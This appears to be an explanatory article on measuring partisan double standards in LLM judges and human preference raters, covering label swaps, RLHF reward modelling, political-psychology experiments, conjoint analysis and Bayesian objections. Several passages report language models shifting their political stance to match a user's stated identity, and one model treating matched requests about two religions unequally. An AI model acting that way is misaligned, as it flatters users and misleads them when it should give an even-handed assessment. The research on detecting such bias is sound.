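# Detecting partisan double standards in AI judges and human preference raters

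## What is a partisan double standard, and who judges an AI model's answers?

A partisan double standard means judging the same act differently because of the actor's political identity, when that identity is irrelevant to the question asked. Suppose a senator bills the public for a private flight to a family wedding, and a judge rates how serious this is from 0 (trivial) to 10 (grave). The judge reads the story once with a Democratic senator and once with a Republican one, with every other detail the same. If the Democrat gets a 5 and the Republican a 7, the party label has moved the verdict by two points.

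Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve them by grading their answers. The graders can be paid people, models trained on those people's choices, or other language models. If a grader is more lenient toward one party's senator than another's, the model trained on its grades can develop the same bias.

A little notation makes the idea measurable. Write s(act, label) for the score that a judge gives to an act when the actor carries a given label, D for Democrat or R for Republican. The label effect for one act is the difference between the two scores:

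label effect = s(act, D) − s(act, R)

For the flight, the difference is 5 − 7 = −2. On a scale of seriousness, a negative number means the judge is harsher on Republicans. The label effect for a set of acts is the average of these differences. This kind of experiment, which changes only the actor's stated identity, is called a label swap. Some judges pick the better of two texts instead of giving a score. For them, s can stand for how often the judge picks a particular text, and the subtraction is the same.

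Averaging matters because a single pair of scores is weak evidence of a double standard. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations score government actions from −5 to +5 and ran each prompt twice in a row. The two runs differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, so a gap of half a point between two senators could be noise. But averaging can also hide double standards that cancel out. If a judge is two points harsher on Democrats over flights and two points harsher on Republicans over hiring relatives, the average label effect is zero.

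The condition about relevance also matters, because some questions do depend on party. A judge does not need to know the senator's party to say how serious the misuse of money was, but does need to know it to predict which party's leaders will defend the senator.

### Slant, severity and sycophancy

Political slant is a general preference for one side's positions. A judge that favours higher fuel taxes may score a speech for them above a speech against them, whoever gives the speech, and still give both senators a 6 for the flight. That judge has a slant but no double standard about acts. A judge with centrist opinions can still fail a label swap. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political values in language models, assumes that any judge model has a political lean, so it uses three judges from different points on the spectrum. As a check, the judges scored a clearly left-leaning text, a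 clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The averages were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, so the judges rated the balanced text as mildly left-leaning. A slanted judge can pass a label swap because a constant offset like this cancels when one score is subtracted from the other to get the label effect.

The two are easy to confuse in real data. In Vasilyev's experiment, chatbots estimated the long-term effect on the country of 40 real decisions by the last four US administrations. The average score was +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. All five configurations ranked the administrations in that order. This may be partisanship, but no action appears under two different presidents, so the scores alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from the decisions' real consequences, a slant towards one side's policies,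 or a penalty attached to a president's name. Separating these would require attributing the same action to different presidents, which is easier with invented cases because a chatbot will recognise a famous decision whatever name is on it.

A strong opinion is also not a double standard if the judge applies it to everyone. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give the example of a person who hates cats but isn't biased against cats in particular, because they dislike all animals equally. Similarly, a judge who gives a 10 to every politician who misuses public money is severe but has a label effect of zero. A harsh verdict on a Republican is evidence of a double standard only if the judge is more lenient with a Democrat who did the same thing.

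Sycophancy means fitting an answer to the person who asks. Here the senator stays the same, but the score changes because the user has mentioned being a conservative. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, isolated this effect in 13 language models. They wrote 450 short news events with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked each model for an opinion on them. In one condition, the prompt also described the user as belonging to one of nine American political types, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives", but didn't say what the user thought of the event. Every model shifted towards the side the description suggested. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the two most changeable models moved by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left, while the steadiest had a total range of 4 points.

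Fu and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which a user states an opinion but no identity. Across the 13 models, those more sensitive to a bare identity tended to be less sensitive to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Thirteen models is a small sample, but the result suggests that passing one test of political influence may not mean a model will pass another. When a test swaps a senator's party label, the description of the user also has to stay constant, or sycophancy will contaminate the result.

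### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing, and at that stage it tends to reproduce what the writing contains, including the harmful parts. Preference training then teaches the model to produce responses that its judges prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The account below follows Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical study of the judges' role.

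Suppose a user asks an AI model how serious it is that a Republican senator billed the public for a private flight. The model produces two responses. Response A calls it a grave breach of trust, and response B calls it a lapse that repayment would settle. A preference rater, a person paid to compare two responses or score a single one, picks A. If several raters see the same pair, the developers combine their votes, often into a single winner, in which case a three-to-two split is recorded only as a win for A.

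Developers next use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any response a single number for how good it is. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns a difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of responses A and B. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

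Developers fit the model by adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising a penalty for each comparison, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the chosen response's reward is already 2 higher than the other's, the penalty is about 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the penalty is about 2.13 and the correction is stronger. Where raters pick the harsh response in 73% of similar cases, fitting pushes the reward gap towards 1. The data don't include raters' reasons, so choosing A because it was better argued is recorded in the same way as choosing A because the senator was a Republican.

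The last step trains the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm also penalises the policy for moving too far from a frozen earlier copy. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the choices.

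An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare texts, can replace the human rater at several points in this sequence. It can choose between A and B, so that the reward model learns from a machine's preferences. It can also score responses against written criteria during training, or grade the finished model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale use of the idea, a language model decides which of two responses better fits a written principle. LLM judges are appealing largely because they cost less than human raters. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI preference less than a cent.

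Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". The description of AI data extends easily to party labels, because a judge model that favors one party will repeat that bias in every comparison. It is less certain that human data is low-bias in this case, because raters' partisanship averages out only if they lean in different directions, and Lambert lists who the raters are as an open question in the field. The usual precautions do not address partisan bias either. An early and influential judge prompt, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them, but it includes no such instruction about the people the responses discuss.

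### Where an identity can enter

The main subject here is the label of the actor in the text, in this case the senator. The closest parallel in language models is Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas's finding, summarised by Phan and colleagues, that models classify a hypothetical incident as terrorism more readily if the perpetrator is Muslim or right-wing than if the perpetrator is Christian or left-wing. USApp's *People are more likely to describe a violent event as terrorism* (2017) reports a similar effect in human readers, though the identity was religion, not party. *Poli-Bias* (2026) studies international conflicts and compares a model's responses when one country is swapped for another. It relies on an LLM judge that could itself favour a country, so the researchers hid the countries' names in a subset of the pairs and had the judge score them again. The scores changed only slightly.

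Authors, users and raters have identities as well, and evidence about them is useful for comparison.

An author's identity can affect a judgment when the judge knows or can guess who wrote the text. For example, an essay on the flight might carry the byline of a Democratic or a Republican strategist, while the judge rates only the quality of its argument. Cues other than a name, such as dialect, can also suggest who the author is. Phan and colleagues cite research by Valentin Hofmann and others in which language models made racist decisions about speakers based on their dialect, but disavowed racial bias when it came up openly.

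Sycophancy works through the user's identity, and it extends beyond politics. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated the wrongness of the same act differently for users in different roles, including a lobbyist, a casino pit boss and a car salesperson. The size of the shift varied widely between acts and between the two models, so a result for one act does not reliably predict the result for another.

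The rater's party also matters. A Republican rater may be lenient towards a co-partisan, a person who shares the rater's party, and a Democratic rater may be equally lenient the other way. If a pool contains equal numbers of each, the average label effect can be zero even though every rater is partial. Whether developers should correct such raters depends on which of three roles, distinguished by Coyne, the raters have. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or hold some authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, designers who want one standard for both parties can overrule a partisan choice, but in the third they have a reason to accept a representative pool's verdict even where they disagree with it.

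### Why a double standard is hard to notice

A reader who knows the issue can spot a slanted answer by reading it, but a double standard shows only when verdicts on matching cases are compared. A score of 7 for a Republican's flight is defensible, and so is a 5 for a Democrat's. Phan and colleagues describe this kind of bias as "only detectable in aggregate". In their leading example, GPT-5.5 responded to a request to criticise Christianity with a list of harms under ten headings. Given the same request about Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements. Either reply might seem acceptable on its own. The two religions have different histories, so they are a looser match than two senators on the same flight. Automated checks on single answers can also miss bias. Fu and colleagues had a panel of LLM judges flag responses that treated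 one position as the only defensible one. The panel flagged 18% of responses when the models had no information about the user, 38% when the user stated an opinion, and only 30% when the user gave just an identity, even though the identity had clearly moved the models' stance. In ordinary use, a user asks about one senator and a rater grades that answer, with no matching answer about a senator from the other party to compare it with unless someone deliberately produces one.

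## How have political psychologists tested people for double standards?

Political psychologists use the same label swap on people, but they usually show each participant only one version of the story, which a computer chooses at random. A participant who rated both a Democratic senator's flight and an identical flight by a Republican would guess the purpose of the study and could give both the same rating. With enough participants, the groups that saw each version will be alike on average in everything but the label, so the difference between their mean ratings estimates the label effect. However, this method measures only a group's average double standard, not any individual's.

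*Mine is a likable rogue, yours is a degenerate criminal* (Claassen and Ensley, 2017) used this design to study reactions to dirty campaign tricks in a nationally representative 2010 survey of 1,000 American adults. Some participants read a short news story about a campaign that stole its opponent's yard signs. Others read about a campaign whose automated phone calls gave the opponent's likely supporters the wrong voting hours, and a control group read no story. The researchers randomly made the campaign Republican or Democratic and changed nothing else in the story. Participants then rated how serious such actions were and whether they were justifiable.

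Republicans rated a Democratic campaign's trick as more serious and less justifiable than Democrats did, and the pattern reversed when the campaign was Republican. Claassen and Ensley had expected people to take the phone calls much more seriously than the stolen signs, but the choice of trick made no appreciable difference, perhaps because each participant read about only one and had no other to compare it with.

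### Leniency towards one's own side or harshness towards the other

A gap like this can arise because people excuse their own party, judge the other party more harshly, or both. Distinguishing these explanations requires a neutral benchmark, so Claassen and Ensley used the participants who identified with neither party. These independents rated the tricks much as partisans rated their own party's. Partisans differed from independents only in judging the opposing party's tricks more harshly, so the researchers found little evidence that people played down their own side's misconduct.

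But independents may differ from partisans in other ways, such as how closely they follow politics. Partisans' own judgments of a culprit with no stated party give a cleaner benchmark. *Unequal Punishment?*, by Druckman, Jin and colleagues, used this benchmark to study criminal punishment. In December 2024 they recruited 2,640 white Americans who identified with or leaned towards one of the two parties. Each read about a man convicted of six political crimes in turn: protesting without a permit, vandalism, throwing rocks, arson, assault with a deadly weapon and murder. The man was randomly described as a Democrat, a Republican or of no clear party, and as white, Black or of no clear race. These descriptions stayed the same in all six cases. Participants chose a sentence on an 11-step scale, from community service to more than 20 years in prison, and rated their support for a pardon from 0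 to 100.

Participants gave a man from the other party sentences about half a step (0.55) longer than they gave the man of no clear party. Leniency towards one's own party was less consistent. Democrats gave fellow Democrats shorter sentences than they gave the man of no clear party. Republicans gave fellow Republicans longer sentences than they gave him, but still shorter ones than they gave Democrats.

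When Democratic participants sentenced a white man for vandalism, the predicted sentence was 2.10 if he was a Democrat and 2.61 if he was a Republican, on a scale where 2 means one to three days in jail and 3 means four to 30 days. Support for pardoning him was 33 points if he was a Democrat and 27 if he was a Republican. These differences are modest, but they appeared even though the same participants had rated the importance of equality before the law at about 92 out of 100 before reading any of the cases.

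Druckman and colleagues repeated the experiment in spring 2025 with 1,337 white and 1,120 Black participants, this time without the unlabelled man. Across both experiments they made 12 comparisons, analysing sentences and pardons separately for each race and party group. Nine showed a statistically significant bias towards co-partisans. The three exceptions were white Republicans' support for pardons in the first experiment and two comparisons among Black Republicans, of whom there were only 164, too few for a precise estimate. Black participants of both parties and white Democrats were more lenient towards perpetrators labelled Black. White Republicans on average treated Black and white perpetrators alike, which suggests that a group can have a double standard about party without having one about race.

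In both the campaign and the crime experiments, swapping the culprit's party also changed the victim's. For example, a Democratic campaign's dirty trick hurts Republicans. In the crime experiment, Druckman and colleagues indicated the culprit's party by saying whom he had protested against, so the "Democrat" had led a protest against Republicans. A Republican who gives him a longer sentence may be reacting to his party or to an attack on their own. This may partly explain why harshness towards opponents was the more consistent finding. A scenario about a senator's private flight avoids this problem because the public pays for the flight whichever party the senator belongs to.

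### Condemning the act and still backing the party

The result also depends on what the researcher asks. Someone can judge cheating by both parties equally harshly and still want their own party to govern. *Why Don't Partisans Sanction Electoral Malpractice?* (Aarslew, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate these two attitudes, run on about 2,500 adults in Denmark and 2,500 in Mexico.

Participants imagined an election that a named party's candidate had won. Three quarters of them read that the party had benefited from cheating: many voters had taken money for their votes, many had been threatened with losing social benefits, or someone had added fake ballots to the boxes. The rest read only that there had been more televised debates than usual. This harmless version matters because a voter who dislikes the Danish Social Democrats will give a Social Democratic government a low score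 even if it won honestly. Comparing the cheating and harmless versions for the same party let Aarslew separate the effect of cheating from the effect of liking or disliking the winner.

News of cheating lowered ratings of the election's fairness by 1.68 standard deviations in Denmark and 0.83 in Mexico. Supporters of the guilty party lowered their ratings along with everyone else, and Aarslew concluded that participants did not apply a partisan double standard. The evidence is less clear on how much participants liked the resulting government. The guilty party's supporters, starting higher, withdrew more points of support than its opponents, but opponents withdrew a larger share of their initial support. In Denmark, support fell by 48% among strong supporters and 60% among strong opponents, and in Mexico by 31% and 40%. The fairness rating is better evidence on double standards because it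 is closer to a judgment of the cheating itself.

Despite this, strong partisans still preferred their own side. In Denmark, people who strongly liked the winning party supported it more after it had cheated than people who strongly disliked the winner did after a clean election, by about 30 percentage points. In Mexico the gap was about 38 points. A researcher who had asked only which government people preferred might have wrongly concluded that partisans didn't think their own party's cheating was serious.

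Aarslew's null result conflicts with the American findings on dirty tricks, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. One possibility is that a stolen yard sign is easier to excuse than the cheating in Aarslew's stories, which was presented as an established fact, involved many votes, and left little room for a charitable reading.

Results can also vary from question to question within one sample. Buterbaugh, Ng and Gawronski (2026) presented a study of 455 people, *Double Standards and Moral Misperceptions Among Political Partisans*, at a psychology convention in May. Democrats and Republicans each saw the other side as more spiteful, more supportive of undemocratic candidates and more supportive of partisan violence. The remaining measures showed no double-standard effects. The measures that did show a difference concern what opponents are like, and a low opinion of opponents'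 character doesn't necessarily make people judge a particular act more harshly.

### Is one party more biased than the other?

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) surveyed 951 visitors to a psychology website. Democrats described the average Republican as much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans said the opposite.

A single experiment can seem to prove one side right. In *Partisan Bias in Responses to Sexual Misconduct Allegations Against Male Politicians*, Clarke, Klas and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans how legitimate they found a female staffer's allegation against a politician who was a Democrat, a Republican or unaffiliated. In the first study, with 341 participants, Republicans were less inclined than Democrats to see the allegation as legitimate, whatever the politician's party. The two groups differed in how severely they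 judged, but neither treated its own politicians differently from the other party's. When the study was repeated with 301 Democrats and 301 Republicans, only the Republicans showed a partisan bias.

This does not show that only Republicans have a double standard about such allegations. The first study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Similar effects in two groups can also fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. To show that the parties differ, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly, ideally across many studies.

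Ditto and colleagues tested for double standards with a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier research. They looked for experiments that asked liberals and conservatives in the United States to evaluate closely matched information favourable to one side or the other. They included 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. Of these, 27 changed the source of the information, as a label swap does. In one, by Cohen, participants judged the same welfare policy, which was said to be backed by either Democrats or Republicans in Congress. The other 24 changed the content. In a classic experiment by Lord and others, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of a study that found the penalty either did or did not deter murder.

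The average effect was a correlation of r = 0.245 between whether the information suited a participant's politics and how favourably the participant judged it. A correlation of 0 would mean no partisan bias, and 1 would mean that politics determined every rating. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes with political fit, here about 6%. This sounds tiny, but most of the variation in any set of ratings comes from differences between people and from noise. For two groups of equal size, r can be converted into a gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

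d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.49 / 0.97 ≈ 0.5

If ratings of the senator's flight had a standard deviation of two points, an average-sized bias would shift them by about one point. If the ratings also followed a bell curve, a random rating of one's own side would be more favourable than a random rating of the other side about 64% of the time, compared with 50% without bias.

The averages for liberals and conservatives were almost the same, at 0.235 and 0.255. Ditto and colleagues also calculated the difference within each experiment, and those differences averaged 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038, so any overall difference between the two groups in these experiments is probably very small.

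Individual experiments varied much more. In one on health care, the correlation was 0.106 for liberals and 0.449 for conservatives. In another, on several social policies, it was 0.536 for liberals and −0.201 for conservatives, who leaned slightly against their own side. So it is unsurprising that one study of misconduct allegations found bias only among Republicans. The overall effect also varied between studies. Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect in 95% of comparable studies would fall between 0.003 and 0.486, from almost zero to about twice the average. The effect in the dirty-tricks experiment was 0.194, a little below average, and five experiments on the behaviour of presidents averaged 0.285.

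The figure of 0.245 may be somewhat too high. The 42 published studies averaged 0.266 and the nine unpublished ones 0.139, as would happen if large effects were easier to publish. However, a standard check for missing small studies showed no sign of a problem. The figure also pools different kinds of judgment. Voters may learn something useful about a welfare policy from a party's support for it, so it is debatable whether favouring their own party's policy is a bias. The average was nearly the same whether the experimenters changed the source (0.251) or the content (0.236), which suggests that the effect is not confined to party endorsements. The researchers compared only two camps, so the results provide little evidence about moderates.

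### Conjoint experiments

A simple label swap leaves readers to guess the person's other traits. If they learn that a senator is a Republican, they may also imagine someone older, more religious or more rural, and their reaction to those traits would look like an effect of party. A conjoint experiment reduces this problem by stating several such details and varying them all at random. Market researchers have used the method since the early 1970s. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) is the standard account for political scientists.

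The researcher lists the attributes of a case and the values each can take. For the senator, these might be party (Democrat or Republican), act (private flight or hiring a relative), cost ($2,000, $20,000 or $200,000) and whether the senator has repaid the money. A computer randomly picks a value for each attribute and combines them into a profile, such as a Republican who hired a relative at a cost of $20,000 and has repaid nothing. The participant rates the profile, or chooses between two profiles shown side by side, and then sees new random ones.

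This example has only 24 possible profiles, but real experiments often have far more than anyone could test. One by Hainmueller and colleagues described presidential candidates by eight attributes, which allowed 186,624 combinations, but its 311 participants rated only 3,466 profiles. Researchers can still estimate the effect of a single attribute, because every profile with a 60-year-old candidate provides information about the effect of being 60, whatever the candidate's religion or profession.

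The quantity that researchers usually report is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the verdict when one attribute changes from a value t₀ to a value t₁:

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = Σₐ E[Y(t₁, a) − Y(t₀, a)] × p(a)

Y is the rating, or 1 for a chosen profile and 0 for a rejected one. The letter a stands for one combination of all the other attributes, including those of the rival profile if participants choose between two. E is the average over participants, and p(a) is the weight given to combination a.

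To calculate the AMCE of party for the senator, researchers take one combination of the other attributes, such as a $20,000 flight that the senator has not repaid, and subtract the average rating with a Republican senator from the average rating with a Democratic one. They repeat this for every other combination and take the weighted average of the differences. If the computer draws party independently of everything else, they can instead subtract the average rating of all the Republican profiles from the average rating of all the Democratic ones. The result is the label effect, averaged over acts, costs and repayment.

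The AMCE can change with the weights given to different profiles. Suppose that participants are two points harsher on Republicans over flights and treat the parties equally over hiring relatives. If half the profiles involve flights, the AMCE is −1. If 90% do, it is −1.8, even though participants' standards are the same. This can matter in practice. In the experiments on criminal punishment, partisan differences were less consistent for the gravest crimes, which participants wanted to punish severely whoever committed them. A set of cases made up mostly of murders could therefore hide a bias that shows up for vandalism. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that researchers could choose weights that exaggerate an effect, and recommend weighting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason not to.

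The method also assumes that a participant's verdict on one profile doesn't depend on the profiles they saw earlier, and that in a pair it doesn't matter which profile is on the left. Researchers can check the first assumption by comparing answers to the first task with answers to later ones. They also have to account for the similarity among one person's answers. Five ratings from a strict participant will all tend to be high, so they carry less information than ratings from five different people. Researchers usually account for this by treating each person's answers as a cluster when they calculate the margin of error.

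The purpose of a conjoint experiment is harder for participants to guess. Someone choosing between two offenders who differ in age, job, party and crime can justify the choice in many ways, so they are under less pressure to hide a partisan preference.

### How a pooled effect can hide two opposite ones

An AMCE averages over participants as well as cases, which is a problem if Democrats and Republicans have opposite double standards. In the invented example below, participants rate the seriousness of the senator's conduct from 0 to 10, and each group is two points harsher on the other party.

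| Participants | Democratic senator | Republican senator | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Republicans | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both, 70% Democrats | 5.6 | 6.4 | −0.8 |

The pooled effect is zero only when the sample has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. With 70% Democrats, the sample looks mildly biased against Republicans, so the pooled effect depends as much on who took part as on how they judge.

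One solution is to ask participants for their party before they see any profiles, then calculate the AMCE separately for each party's supporters. Another is to relabel each senator as a co-partisan or an opponent of the person judging. In the example, opponents then score two points higher than co-partisans in any mix of participants. But relabelling can hide a bias that both parties share. Suppose everyone in both parties is biased against Republicans, and gives Democratic senators a 5 and Republican senators a 6. Democrats are then one point harsher on opponents than on co-partisans and Republicans are one point more lenient, so the two differences cancel out in a pool with equal numbers of each. A thorough analysis therefore reports the effect of the party label within each party's supporters as well as the effect of sharing the judge's party.

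An AMCE is always relative to a baseline value, which also makes groups harder to compare when there are more than two labels. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) showed that the choice of baseline can change the apparent difference between groups, and even reverse its sign. Suppose that Democratic participants give Democratic, Republican and independent senators a 5, a 7 and a 6, and that Republican participants give them a 5, a 7 and a 4. With independents as the baseline, the effect of being a Democrat is −1 in the first group and +1 in the second, so the groups seem to disagree about Democrats. With Republicans as the baseline, the effect is −2 in both groups and the apparent disagreement disappears, because the groups differ only in how they rate independents.

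Leeper and colleagues recommend reporting marginal means, which are the average ratings each group gives to all profiles with a particular value. In this example, those are the six numbers above, which show where the groups differ. Marginal means also show whether one group is harsher on everybody, which you can't tell from the difference in ratings between two labels.

### Party against the seriousness of the act

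A conjoint experiment can also show how much a party label matters compared with what the person did. Phillips, Munis and colleagues (2025) used one to study political violence in *When Push Comes to Shove*. Participants imagined a protest in their state's capital that turned violent and led to many arrests. The researchers stated each offender's registered party directly and deliberately did not say what the protest was about. This avoids much of the problem in the earlier experiments, where the culprit's party also determined which side had been attacked.

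The offence had one of four targets (a small business, a counter-protester, a police officer or a government building) and one of three levels of severity. For the police officer, the levels were a threat, a punch and a severe injury with a weapon. For the government building, they were graffiti, significant damage and burning it down. The offender's party could be Republican, Democratic, independent or none. The profile also gave the offender's age, occupation, gender, race, marital status, number of children and place of residence.

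In the first of two experiments, 3,402 people each judged five offenders, one at a time, for a total of 17,010 profiles. They chose a punishment for each offender, assuming a court had found the offender guilty. About 76% of the punishments included jail time. The average sentence was 2.1 years, but a few long sentences raised it, and the median was about four months.

Severity had by far the largest effect. Participants jailed 55% of those who committed the mildest acts. The share was 25 percentage points higher for moderately severe acts and 37 points higher for the most severe ones. The average sentence was just under a year for the mildest acts, 1.4 years for moderately severe ones and 4.1 years for the most severe. At the same level of severity, participants gave sentences almost a year longer for offences against the police than for offences against a counter-protester or a small business.

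Party had a much smaller effect. Participants were about 2.4 percentage points more likely to jail an opponent than a co-partisan, and gave opponents sentences about four months longer. The difference in the likelihood of jail between mild and severe acts was about 15 times as large as the difference between opponents and co-partisans. Still, four months is about a sixth of the average sentence, which would matter to a real defendant.

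Phillips and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants could not punish everyone. They showed 3,065 people pairs of offenders (38,682 profiles in total) and asked which of the two should go free without charge. Participants were 6 percentage points more likely to release a co-partisan than an opponent. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which was about jailing an offender rather than choosing between two. But the researchers had expected a forced choice to expose double standards better, since it gives participants less room to appear impartial by being tough on everyone. Severity again had a larger effect than party.

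The party effect also varied between people. Before the task, participants in the second experiment rated how warmly they felt towards each party from 0 to 100. Those who felt about equally warm towards both treated co-partisans and opponents alike, and a difference appeared once the gap in warmth reached about 25 points. The researchers did not manipulate these feelings, so the result doesn't establish that hostility causes the double standard. It does mean that two pools of raters with the same numbers of Democrats and Republicans could behave differently.

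Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about the acts themselves and ranked them in a similar order. Republicans were somewhat harsher in a few cases, but this difference in severity is not a double standard. For example, they gave about eight extra months for punching a police officer or burning down a small business.

After making the forced choices, a little over half of the participants explained their decisions in an optional comment. Nearly half of those who commented either said that only the act mattered or mentioned only the act. Phillips and colleagues relied on the choices rather than these explanations, because people may give the answer that sounds fair or may not know what influenced them. The choices showed that the offender's party had an effect.

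## When is a different verdict a double standard, and when is it a reasonable inference?

A party label can carry information, so a verdict that changes with the label is not always unfair. For example, a story about a senator's private flight may leave out whether the senator knew the public would pay. Readers then have to guess, and they may guess differently for a Democrat and a Republican while condemning deliberate misuse equally in both. Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, raised this objection to a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues that found similar levels of partisan bias in liberals and conservatives.

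Baron and Jost mainly disputed the claim that the two sides are equally biased. They argued that the experimenters had chosen issues and materials for other purposes, in ways that hid differences between the sides, and that other research finds more good habits of reasoning among liberals. Their objection to the measure itself matters more here because it applies to any label swap. They held that it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs", and that it makes no sense to speak of bias without some standard of accuracy and consistency.

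### How one standard can produce two verdicts

Bayes's theorem is the rule for how far evidence should move a belief. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

Suppose a senator's office has billed the public for the flight, and the story doesn't say whether this was deliberate. A rater believes that such bills are deliberate 40% of the time when the politician is a Republican and 20% when the politician is a Democrat. The story adds that the claim form describes the wedding trip as official travel. The rater considers this description three times as likely if the billing was deliberate as if it was a mistake. The rater's probability that the billing was deliberate therefore rises from 40% to 67% for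 the Republican (odds of 2 to 3 become 2 to 1) and from 20% to 43% for the Democrat (odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4).

This rater gives deliberate misuse an 8 for seriousness and an honest mistake a 2, whoever is responsible. Weighting these scores by the probability of intent gives the Republican 0.67 × 8 + 0.33 × 2 = 6.0 and the Democrat 0.43 × 8 + 0.57 × 2 = 4.6. The party label moves the rating by 1.4 points even though the rater applies the same standard to both. If the rater is told that the senator knowingly billed the public, the probability of intent is 100% for either party and both senators get an 8.

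A second rater believes that 30% of such bills are deliberate misuse, whichever party the senator belongs to, and the claim form raises that estimate to 56%. But this rater scores deliberate misuse 9.1 if the senator is a Republican and 6.6 if the senator is a Democrat. On the vague story, the two raters give identical scores.

| Rater | Story | Republican | Democrat | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
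| Different beliefs, one standard | Intent unclear | 6.0 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Different beliefs, one standard | Intent stated | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Same beliefs, two standards | Intent unclear | 6.0 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Same beliefs, two standards | Intent stated | 9.1 | 6.6 | −2.5 |

A biased judgment can look the same as an impartial but imperfect one, a problem that Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, calls observational equivalence. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, similarly argued that the findings of climate opinion research could be explained by people rejecting unwelcome facts, or equally well by people wanting the truth but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

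The example can be written as a general formula:

rating = Σ P(f | text, label) × severity(f, label)

A judge's verdict depends on the probability it gives to each possible version of the facts, such as "the senator knew", after reading the text and the label. It also depends on severity, which is the score the judge would give if that version were certain. The judge is making an inference about what happened if the label changes the probability, and applying a double standard if the label changes the severity. When the text settles the facts, only one version is possible, so any remaining label effect must come from severity.

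Cao et al. (2018) discuss a parallel case about gender. Someone who has performed surgery is probably, but not certainly, a doctor, and more men than women are doctors. If performing surgery is equally strong evidence of being a doctor for men and women, a man who has performed surgery is more likely to be a doctor than a woman who has. This bears on what the person's job is, but it gives no reason to grade the man's surgery more highly.

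An inference can also follow Bayes's theorem and still be wrong if it starts from inaccurate beliefs. The figures of 40% and 20% might come from court records or from partisan news, and a Republican rater might reverse them. Developers who train a model on ratings of vague stories may therefore teach it the raters' beliefs about each party, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

### How much of the objection survives the reply

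In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto et al. (2019) agree that prior beliefs should affect a person's conclusion. But Bayes's theorem doesn't provide a way to work out the strength of new evidence (the likelihood ratio), and they argue that people who want the truth should not base it on whether the evidence suits them. For this reason they had included only experiments in which participants evaluated the information itself, such as a study's methods or a politician's behaviour, and left out those that measured only a general attitude afterwards.

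Suppose the first rater in the flight example also treats the same claim form as five-to-one evidence of intent against a Republican but only two-to-one against a Democrat. The probabilities become 77% and 33%, and the gap between them grows from 24 percentage points to 44, because the rater has now double-counted party.

Kahan, a legal scholar who studies political reasoning, defines confirmation bias as weighing evidence by what one already believes. According to Kahan, people who do this entirely will never change their minds, and people who do it partly will reach accurate beliefs more slowly. In politically motivated reasoning, by contrast, the weight depends on what suits a person's political group. This would lead partisans to disagree even on issues too new for them to have beliefs about, which is a reason to test judges on unfamiliar cases.

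But the strength of evidence can't always be judged separately from prior belief. *Reasoning about climate change* points out that when a source's reliability is uncertain, a report that contradicts much of what someone knows can be a good reason to doubt the source. Celniker's answer is to ask narrower questions, such as whether a study had enough participants. A surprising result may justify distrusting a study, but it is hard to see how it could make the same number of participants less adequate.

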